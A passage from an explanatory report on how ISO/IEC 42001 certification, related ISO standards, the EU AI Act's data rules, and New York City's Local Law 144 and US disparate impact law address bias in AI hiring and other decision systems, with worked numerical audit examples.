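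Clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones. It must then assess how each risk could affect the organisation, individuals and society, and compare the result with the criteria. Clause 6.1.4 also requires an impact assessment of how the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and society. The organisation must take the findings into account in its risk assessment.

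Clause 8 requires the organisation to repeat its risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes come up. It must repeat the risk assessment when such changes "are proposed or occur", but the impact assessment only when somebody proposes them. Read strictly, this could mean that if a supplier replaces a model without notice, the organisation has to repeat only the risk assessment at once.

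The impact assessment is the most natural place for bias to come up, because it concerns groups of people. NIST seems to read the standard this way. In its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, NIST recommends that organisations evaluate fairness and bias and document what they find. In a table that matches the framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, it links this recommendation only to the guidance on impact assessment (B.5.4 and B.5.5), not the guidance on testing or data quality.

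### What the controls require

The table shows the controls that matter most for bias, with the numbering of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition.

| Control | What the organisation must do | What the guidance adds |
|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Impact on individuals and groups | Assess and document how the system could affect people throughout its life. | Consider fairness, and the needs of groups such as children, workers, and elderly or disabled people. |
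| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Define how it will test the system and when. | Choose test data that represent the intended use, and set acceptable error rates. |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Define what the system needs once it is running, including monitoring. | Watch for changes in the data, and consider how well the work went without AI. |
| A.7.2 Data management | Set up processes for managing development data. | Consider whether training data represent the setting of use. |
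| A.7.3 Data acquisition | Document how it obtained and selected the data. | Record the demographics of the people in the data and any known or possible biases. |
| A.7.4 Data quality | Set quality requirements and make sure the data meet them. | Consider how bias affects fairness, and adjust the data and model until the result is acceptable for the use. |
| A.7.5 Data provenance | Have a process for recording where data came from. | Include later changes and transfers, and consider whether to verify the record. |
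| A.7.6 Data preparation | Document its preparation methods and its criteria for choosing them. | Preparation includes filling in missing values and labelling the target. |
| A.10.3 Suppliers | Have a process for making sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. | Require a supplier to correct a component whose effects on people conflict with that approach. |

A.10.2 also requires the organisation to make sure its partners, suppliers and customers each know their share of the responsibility. This matters for hiring tools, because the vendor builds the model but the employer often chooses the cutoff and decides whom to interview.

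The guidance in B.7.4 comes closest to requiring fair data, but the organisation decides what is acceptable. The standard defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own requirements for the data, so a company with low requirements can have high-quality data by this definition.

The guidance on labels recommends that an organisation document its labelling process and treat labelling as part of data preparation, but it doesn't specifically recommend checking whether a label measures the right thing. The hospital program that predicted patients' costs instead of their health could have had complete records of where the cost figures came from and still used the wrong label.

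Some auditors may not look for biased labels either. *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001—and ISO 9001—Can Help* (2024), by the audit firm Schellman, lists questions for organisations to ask about each data control. Several concern whether the data represent the intended users, and Schellman says that bias in models often results from poor representation. The article mentions labels only as metadata and as a preparation step. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, biased labels often did more harm than missing groups, so an audit based on these questions could miss the more damaging fault.

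The standard also sets no fairness measure, threshold or test. Its example of a performance measure is the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value into one number. Suppose a tool screens 900 men and 100 women, half of each group is qualified, and the tool selects half of each group. If its F1 score is 0.90 for men and 0.60 for women, its overall score is 0.87. The tool would meet a target of 0.85 even though 20 of the 50 women it selects are unqualified and it rejects 20 of the 50 qualified women.

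A tool that fails its tests can still go into use. Under the guidance, the organisation should reconsider the intended use or manage the shortcomings. It can also list in advance the factors that excuse poor performance, such as low image resolution. These exceptions can hide a performance gap between groups. For example, an exception for badly lit photographs would excuse more of the errors on dark-skinned people than on others.

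There is a case for leaving these choices open. The same standard has to work for a hospital, a bank and a maker of farm machinery, and a fixed threshold would be wrong for many uses. The mathematics of fairness measures also rules out a single set that every system could satisfy. But the standard could still have required every organisation to choose a measure and publish the result.

### The Statement of Applicability

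An organisation records which controls it uses in a Statement of Applicability. To write it, the organisation decides what to do about each risk and checks its list of controls against Annex A for omissions. The statement lists the necessary controls and gives a reason for each inclusion or exclusion. Acceptable reasons for excluding a control include that it is unnecessary according to the risk assessment and that no outside rule requires it. An organisation may exclude a control for one of its AI systems and keep it for the others.

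Excluding a control matters less if a clause requires the same thing. A company that left out the impact assessment controls, A.5.2 to A.5.5, would still have to do the assessment under clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4. No clause repeats the data controls, so a company that justified leaving out A.7.4 would have no duty under the standard to set any requirement for data quality.

An auditor would probably challenge that exclusion at a company that trains its own models. A company that rents a chatbot to rank applicants has a better argument for it, because the provider chose the training data and may not describe them. The company would have to rely mainly on its own tests and on control A.10.3. It can ask the provider for information about bias, but a small customer has little power to make a large provider answer.

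### How certification works

Separate companies called certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO. An organisation hires one, and its auditors compare the organisation's practice with the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for these bodies, divides the first audit into two stages. The auditors first check mainly documents and readiness, then check whether people do what the documents describe. They return at least once a year, and a certificate lasts three years before a full renewal.

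ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, added rules for AI audits (ISO, 2025). A certification body may not advise a client on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out the client's internal audits. It also may not outsource the work. Each auditor needs 24 hours of audit training and at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection. Auditors also need at least one year of experience related to AI, which may count towards the four. The team as a whole must know about bias, data quality and impact assessment.

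These rules do not require anyone on the team to have tested a model for differences between groups. A lead auditor normally needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information security audits can count instead. Some early certificates may therefore come from teams whose leaders know more about security than about fairness.

Before the audit, the certification body has to ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors can't do their job without it, the audit can't go ahead until the client gives them access. So the auditors may see the training data, but they aren't always required to.

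### One vendor's audit

Suppose a vendor takes over the customer-service company's hiring tool, along with its 1,000 rated records, and sells it to call centres. The vendor considers the risk unacceptable if the impact ratio is below 0.8 or if the true positive rates for men and women differ by more than five percentage points. The table shows how the standard applies to this example.

| Step | Clauses and controls | Record the vendor produces | What an auditor can check |
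|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | 4.1 to 4.3 | A statement that the system covers the hiring tool | Whether the scope includes the product that customers buy |
| Assess risks | 6.1.1, 6.1.2, 8.2 | The two limits and a list of risks, including bias against women | Whether the vendor applied its limits consistently |
| Assess impacts | 6.1.4, 8.4, A.5.2 to A.5.5 | A report on who could lose interviews, including applicants over 50 | Whether the risk assessment takes the findings into account |
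| Choose controls | 6.1.3, 8.3 | A Statement of Applicability and a treatment plan | The reasons for exclusions, and a manager's approval of the remaining risk |
| Manage the data | A.4.3, A.7.2 to A.7.6 | An inventory of the records, quality requirements and a log of changes | Whether the data meet the vendor's requirements |
| Test the tool | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.5 | A test plan, results for men and women, and a release decision | Whether the tool met the limits before release |
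| Agree who does what | A.10.2 to A.10.4 | Contracts with suppliers and call centres | Who has to monitor selection rates |
| Monitor | 9.1, A.6.2.6, A.6.2.8 | Selection rates by sex and logs of the tool's use | Whether anyone reads the figures and acts on them |
| Review and correct | 9.2, 9.3, 10.2 | Internal audits, minutes and a list of corrections | Whether the vendor dealt with the causes of problems |

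The vendor tests the tool on records with the managers' ratings. The tool reproduces the ratings exactly, so it selects 60 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women, an impact ratio of 0.83. Its true positive rate is 100 percent for both sexes. The tool is within both limits and the records are in order, so the auditor has no reason to refuse a certificate.

But the managers wrongly marked down one in six of the women who did the job well. The tool's actual true positive rate for women is 83 percent, and the 17-point gap is more than three times the vendor's limit. An alert auditor might notice in the data inventory that managers wrote the ratings to decide pay rises, and ask why the vendor thought them suitable for choosing applicants. The auditor could not insist on a particular test of the labels, though, because the standard doesn't specify one.

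The outcome changes if the vendor adds its own requirement that an independent panel agree with at least 95 percent of the ratings in a sample from each sex. When the outside panel rated 100 men and 100 women, it agreed with the managers about 96 of the men and 90 of the women. The ratings of women fail the requirement, and using them anyway would breach A.7.4. Under clause 10.2, the vendor would have to find the cause, look for similar problems elsewhere and check that its correction worked.

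The standard can thus make an organisation keep a promise about fairness, but the organisation decides what to promise.

### A certificate for the organisation, not the tool

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's process and not its products, so an organisation can hold one while running a biased system, as this vendor does. ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to include a notice that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. Products are certified separately under ISO/IEC 17065, although a product scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests.

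The reply is correct, but it is little comfort to a woman the tool rejects. It also depends on buyers reading the notice. A call centre manager who sees "ISO certified" in a sales brochure could easily think that someone independent has tested the tool for bias.

A certificate must also name the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on. A buyer can ask for that statement to see which controls the vendor left out. However, the vendor only has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", and it may keep its impact assessment private. The guidance in B.8.2 suggests giving users relevant findings from that assessment, particularly about harm to certain demographic groups. A buyer could require these findings in the contract and also ask for the test results by group.

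### Documents that go into more detail

ISO (2024) published its most detailed document on bias, TS 12791, in October 2024. It is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO uses for subjects that are still developing. TS 12791 covers how to treat unwanted bias in machine learning for classification (such as "invite" or "reject") and regression (predicting a quantity). In the same year, European standards bodies adopted it as CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TS 12791:2024* (2024).

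The final draft, which ISO put to a vote in June 2024 (ISO, 2024), requires much more than ISO/IEC 42001. Before evaluating a system, an organisation has to decide how much error it will tolerate and justify its choice. It must set numerical criteria for the system's outputs, such as a maximum false positive rate. It then has to compare results across groups, including those that bias could harm. If the system works better for some groups than others, the organisation must tell the people concerned and explain the difference.

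The draft also requires the organisation to check the data for each group at risk, including whether missing values are spread evenly. If the training data don't record group membership, the organisation has to add it for testing where the available data allow it. For example, a lender can keep customers' sex out of its model but store it separately to check for bias. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such requirement. Without this information, the vendor could not have compared men with women.

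The draft also covers labels in more detail. It warns against assuming that human annotations are of high quality, and it requires organisations to consider, where appropriate, the effects of using labels that stand in for something nobody can observe directly. A data supplier has to disclose how far its annotators agreed with each other, unless the law prevents this. It should also describe their working conditions and summarise their demographics. An organisation that followed these provisions would have had good reason to question the managers' ratings.

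ISO set no threshold in the draft and did not choose between fairness measures. The organisation only has to document why it chose the measures it used. It also has to name the people who helped set the criteria, and those people have to state whether they are satisfied with how the system works. The clause does not cover what happens if they aren't. In Amsterdam, the council of welfare recipients sharply criticised the fraud model, but the city went ahead with its pilot.

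The draft is weaker on decision thresholds and generative AI. It states that raising a threshold tends to give more people a positive outcome. That is true when a high score means high risk, as with loan defaults, but a hiring tool with a higher cutoff selects fewer people. For generative AI, the draft recommends benchmarks such as BBQ and prompts that differ only in the group they mention. An employer who uses a chatbot to rank applicants would need better evidence, because benchmark scores predict bias in use poorly and models often recognise side-by-side comparisons as fairness tests.

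The draft refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, for the choice of measures. The report describes types of bias in data and in human thinking, and ways to measure and treat bias. A technical report sets no requirements, so an organisation can't conform to it or breach it. ISO/IEC 42001 also refers to the report in its guidance on data quality.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality in more depth. Part 2 contains quality measures, some of which an organisation can calculate separately for each group. Part 3 contains management requirements, and its European version is CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 5259-3:2025* (2025). Part 4 describes a process for evaluating data, and TS 12791 relies on it. Part 5, which ISO (2025) added in February 2025, helps boards and other governing bodies oversee this work. The series gives the vendor ways to measure its data, but the vendor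 still has to decide which results are good enough.

ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on the impact assessments that clause 6.1.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires, and ISO/IEC 42006 lists it among the things an audit team should know. Following ISO/IEC 42005 should make an assessment more thorough, but as guidance it does not give a rule for deciding whether a harm to one group is acceptable.

The US agency NIST's 2022 report on bias, SP 1270, sorts bias into systemic, statistical and human kinds. Systemic bias comes from institutional practices, such as those that hold women back at work, and can exist even when no individual is prejudiced. These categories are broader than ISO/IEC 42001's guidance on data, and they draw attention to faults that even a perfectly accurate dataset would contain. The report gives guidance on finding and managing bias but does not offer certification or set a pass mark.

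NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary, but some of the outcomes it lists are more specific than the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. Under the framework, organisations should regularly involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. They should also document any risk they can't or won't measure, give affected people a way to appeal against decisions, and consider workable alternatives that don't use AI. Organisations set their own fairness measures and limits, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001.

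### Whether certification makes systems fairer

The text of the standard can't show whether certified organisations run fairer systems. A study would need results for each group from vendors before and after certification, and from similar uncertified vendors over the same period. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified vendors would mislead, because vendors that are already careful are probably more likely to apply. The researchers would also need labels that don't repeat the vendors' own errors.

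Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, yet Bommasani and colleagues still found adverse impact for some positions in the records of deployed systems. Those records end in 2022, before ISO/IEC 42001 existed, so they can't show what certification would have changed. They suggest, though, that an auditor who looks only at how a vendor builds its models can miss what happens to applicants. Regular monitoring of each job under A.6.2.6 might have revealed the adverse impact if the vendor had chosen to track selection rates by race and enough applicants had stated their race.

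Amsterdam's welfare model is better evidence for a managed process. The city's pilot kept an unfair model from going into full use, although the process did not produce a fair one. ISO/IEC 42001 would also have allowed the city to accept the remaining risk and continue, as long as the designated manager approved.

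## What the law requires and how well organisations comply

ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation decide what to promise about fairness, but some laws give it less choice. The EU's AI Act requires companies that build certain systems to examine their data for bias, and New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of some hiring tools. The EU duties don't apply until December 2027, so the evidence on compliance comes mainly from New York.

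### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer, such as an employer, uses it. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including selecting job applicants, assessing people's credit and deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, adjust and test a model. The table shows how the article's main duties would apply to the customer-service company's records if the company were selling its hiring tool.

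| Duty under Article 10 | What the provider would have to deal with |
|---|---|
| Record where the data came from and why someone first collected them | Managers wrote the ratings to decide pay rises. |
| State what the data should measure | The tool assumes that a manager's rating measures good work. |
| Examine the data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination | Managers rated 60 percent of the men "good" and 50 percent of the women. |
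| Take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | An outside panel could rate a sample again. |
| Identify gaps in the data | People over 50 make up 4 percent of the records but 15 percent of the applicants. |
| Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | The records cover only people whom the company hired. |

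Article 10 requires more than ISO/IEC 42001 does on labels. Under it, the developer of the hospital program that predicted patients' costs would have had to write down its assumption that cost measures the need for care, and a regulator could then have challenged that assumption.

Article 10 contains no numbers, though, so the text doesn't specify how much under-representation is too much or how large a gap the provider must correct. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, but providers choose both themselves.

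An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may unintentionally take on a provider's legal duties, because this use can change the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, sets out the help that the chatbot's developer must then give, including technical documents, information about known faults and access for testing. The developer does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system, in which case the employer could be answerable for training data it has never seen.

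### The delay to December 2027

The same regulation postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including those in Article 10, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The European Union said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance too expensive.

Two data protection bodies had advised on the draft: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) accepts that some of the reasons for delay may be partly objective, but expresses concern about the effect on fundamental rights.

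Some systems will escape the duties for longer. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that a system on the market before the deadline has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor could therefore start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and go on selling the same design to private employers without ever meeting Article 10. The exemption will probably help vendors less if they build on rented language models, which providers often retire within two years.

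Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that France's equality regulator ruled in October 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory, as the Dutch institute had found earlier that year. In France, women accounted for 93 percent of the views of an advert for preschool teachers and 6 percent of the views of an advert for mechanics. Both rulings followed an investigation by a campaign group, whereas Article 10 would oblige providers to look for bias in their own data.

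### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider can't test a model for ethnic bias without some information about people's ethnicity, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing it. The ban covers "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. It doesn't cover sex or age, so a provider can test for bias against women or older applicants under the ordinary data protection rules.

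Article 10(5) of the original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 regulation replaced it with Article 4a, which extends the exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare for 2027. Anyone who relies on it must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit reuse of the data, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, control and document access, and not share it with other parties. They must also record why they needed the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

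The argument for a wider exception is that bias doesn't come only from providers of systems on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the regulation, presented the change as making it easier to comply with data protection law. The final text adds that deployers can cause bias too, giving the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. Employers, for instance, often choose a hiring tool's cutoff, which can change the gap between groups.

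The EDPB and EDPS supported the wider exception in principle. They accepted that no list of high-risk systems can be complete, and that undetected bias may pose a wider risk than the processing. They objected to the Commission's wording, which lowered the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", or to "necessary and proportionate" for the organisations it newly covered. They argued that any exception should be narrow because the law forbids processing such data in principle. To prevent abuse, they also wanted the exception for other systems limited to cases where bias could do serious enough harm.

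The final text adopts the EDPB and EDPS's position on the main point, requiring strict necessity from everyone who uses the exception. Organisations other than providers of high-risk systems may use it only for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a doesn't oblige these organisations to look for bias.

The stricter wording could limit how many people's ethnicity an organisation may record. Suppose a lender wants to know whether its model recognises reliable borrowers equally well in every ethnic group, and four in five borrowers repay. To estimate each group's true positive rate to within five percentage points, the lender needs data on about 250 people who repaid, or roughly 310 borrowers, from each group. Under a strict necessity test, it would struggle to justify recording the ethnicity of all its customers.

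Some of the conditions make it harder to test for bias. A provider that deletes its sensitive data after a correction would have to collect more to find out if the correction fails on new applicants, as Amsterdam's did. The ban on access by other parties also makes independent checks harder. Providers can get round this by giving outsiders only totals for each group, as the city did with Lighthouse Reports.

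### The draft standard on bias

The EU leaves much of the detail to technical standards. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, lists November 2024 as the start of work and November 2026 as the German release date of the draft. The draft covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, as well as bias from the design of the algorithm.

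According to Napolitano, the draft requires a provider to do the following:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes sex, race, disability and age.
2. Choose a fairness measure for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Fix the tolerances for error before testing.
4. Test the data and the system's output. Testing its real-world outcomes is only a recommendation.
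5. Record all this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

Fixing the tolerances first makes it harder for a provider to pick a standard that its system happens to meet. The provider also has to show that the system is acceptable, so a small test that finds no significant gap would not be enough.

These steps might not expose unfair labels. The vendor in the ISO/IEC 42001 example also set its limits before testing, but its tool passed because the test labels contained the managers' mistakes.

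The standard may give providers little help with sensitive data. Davenport, who convenes the working group responsible for prEN 18283, wrote in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that standards bodies were not then working on Article 10(5), the predecessor of Article 4a.

Napolitano's main criticism is that providers still decide what counts as fair. They choose the measures and tolerances, and only they and the authorities see the bias profile. A rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose or how large a gap it accepted. Most providers of Annex III systems also assess their own compliance, with no outside audit before launch. DIN's summary gives the criticism some support, since the draft's scope includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". *Standardised bias*, an article on the role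 of European standards bodies, raises broader doubts about whether standardisation is a feasible and legitimate way to protect fundamental rights.

There is good reason to let providers choose which fairness measure to use, because common measures conflict when base rates differ between groups, and a measure that suits a cancer scan may not suit a bail decision. But the people affected should be able to see what providers chose. If providers published even a summary of the bias profile, researchers and applicants could challenge a badly chosen measure before it did much harm.

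### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not count as proof of compliance with the AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the harmonised standards that the EU has listed in its Official Journal. Under Article 40, regulators presume that a system complies if it follows those listed standards, but only for the requirements the standards cover, as the European Commission explains in its request to the standards bodies. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 wasn't fully aligned with the Act.

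The European bodies instead wrote their own quality management standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act, and Digital Policy Alert dates its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's public draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), defines quality as meeting the Act's requirements, including its protection of fundamental rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, a vendor whose own criteria allow a 15-point gap between men and women could keep its certificate, but those criteria would not determine whether the gap breached the Act.

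Even EN 18286 covers only how a provider organises its work. The provider would still have to show that the data behind each high-risk system meet Article 10. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can make this easier, because the provider should already have records of its data sources, tests and corrections. The draft of EN 18286 also has an annex that maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

### New York City's Local Law 144

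New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require employers to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion needs an independent audit from the past year. It must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can be misleading when an employer interviews only the few highest-scoring applicants, as in this invented example.

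| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Score above the median | 540 | 460 | 0.85 |
| Invited to interview (the top 5 percent) | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |

The published figure would be 0.85, but the ratio at the employer's own cutoff is 0.67. Auditors may also combine data from several employers, and the pymetrics records show that pooled figures can hide large gaps in particular jobs.

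Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it may then face a discrimination claim. The audits also leave out age and disability. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company that settled a federal lawsuit over claims that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit under the law could miss a rule like that.

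Few employers have published audits. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported finding audit results from only five companies. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators later checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer whose recruiters read each application alongside the score can conclude that its tool is exempt, and it doesn't have to publish that conclusion or its reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer has no tool, is exempt, or is breaking the law. The study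 calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

Employers' discretion over whether the law covers them can also make published audit results look better than the results of all audits. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 30 get an impact ratio below 0.8. If 25 of those 30 decide that the law doesn't cover them and publish nothing, only 5 of the 75 public audits, or about 7 percent, will show a low ratio. Nearly all the audits in the study reported ratios above 0.8. The study suggests discretion as a possible explanation, but it could not establish how often employers withhold low results this way.

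In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's summary.

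The department had also received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence that applicants were satisfied, because people can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Those who did try to complain may not have got through, since the city's helpline correctly routed only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

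The EU could face a similar problem. A provider can conclude that its Annex III system isn't high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed that these systems no longer be registered in a public database. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption without good reason. The final regulation kept a simpler form of registration, so the EU, unlike New York, will at least have a register of the companies that claim to be exempt. Authorities can also ask for a provider's assessment.

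### Disparate impact in the United States

Local Law 144 requires employers to measure disparate impact, but federal employment law can make them liable for it. The US Supreme Court recognised this kind of liability in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. According to the order, disparate impact liability treats unequal outcomes as a sign of discrimination even when nobody intended to discriminate and everyone faced the same rule. The order states that this forces employers to take race into account and balance their workforce to avoid lawsuits, contrary to merit and to equal treatment under the Constitution. It directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and the Attorney General to start repealing disparate impact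 rules for organisations that receive federal money.

The concern about hiring by numbers has some basis, because selecting applicants by group is the easiest way to meet the four-fifths rule. But the 1991 law bars employers from adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race or sex, and employers can defend an unequal effect by justifying the practice that caused it.

Agencies soon acted on the order. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, told its staff to close cases that rested on disparate impact alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. The Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate impact cases in 2026.

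An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue employers. If the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday succeed, applicants will also be able to sue some software vendors. But they now have to gather the evidence without the commission's help, and few can find out how a tool scored other people.

Several states have their own rules. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring and promotion. It also forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. Another executive order, from December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

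California's employment rules on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on discrimination, including disparate impact, to automated tools, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Unlike New York City, California does not require a bias audit, but a court may consider whether the employer tested its tool, how thorough and recent the tests were, and how it responded to the results. An employer that never tests will therefore have a weaker defence if an applicant shows that the tool disadvantages a protected group.
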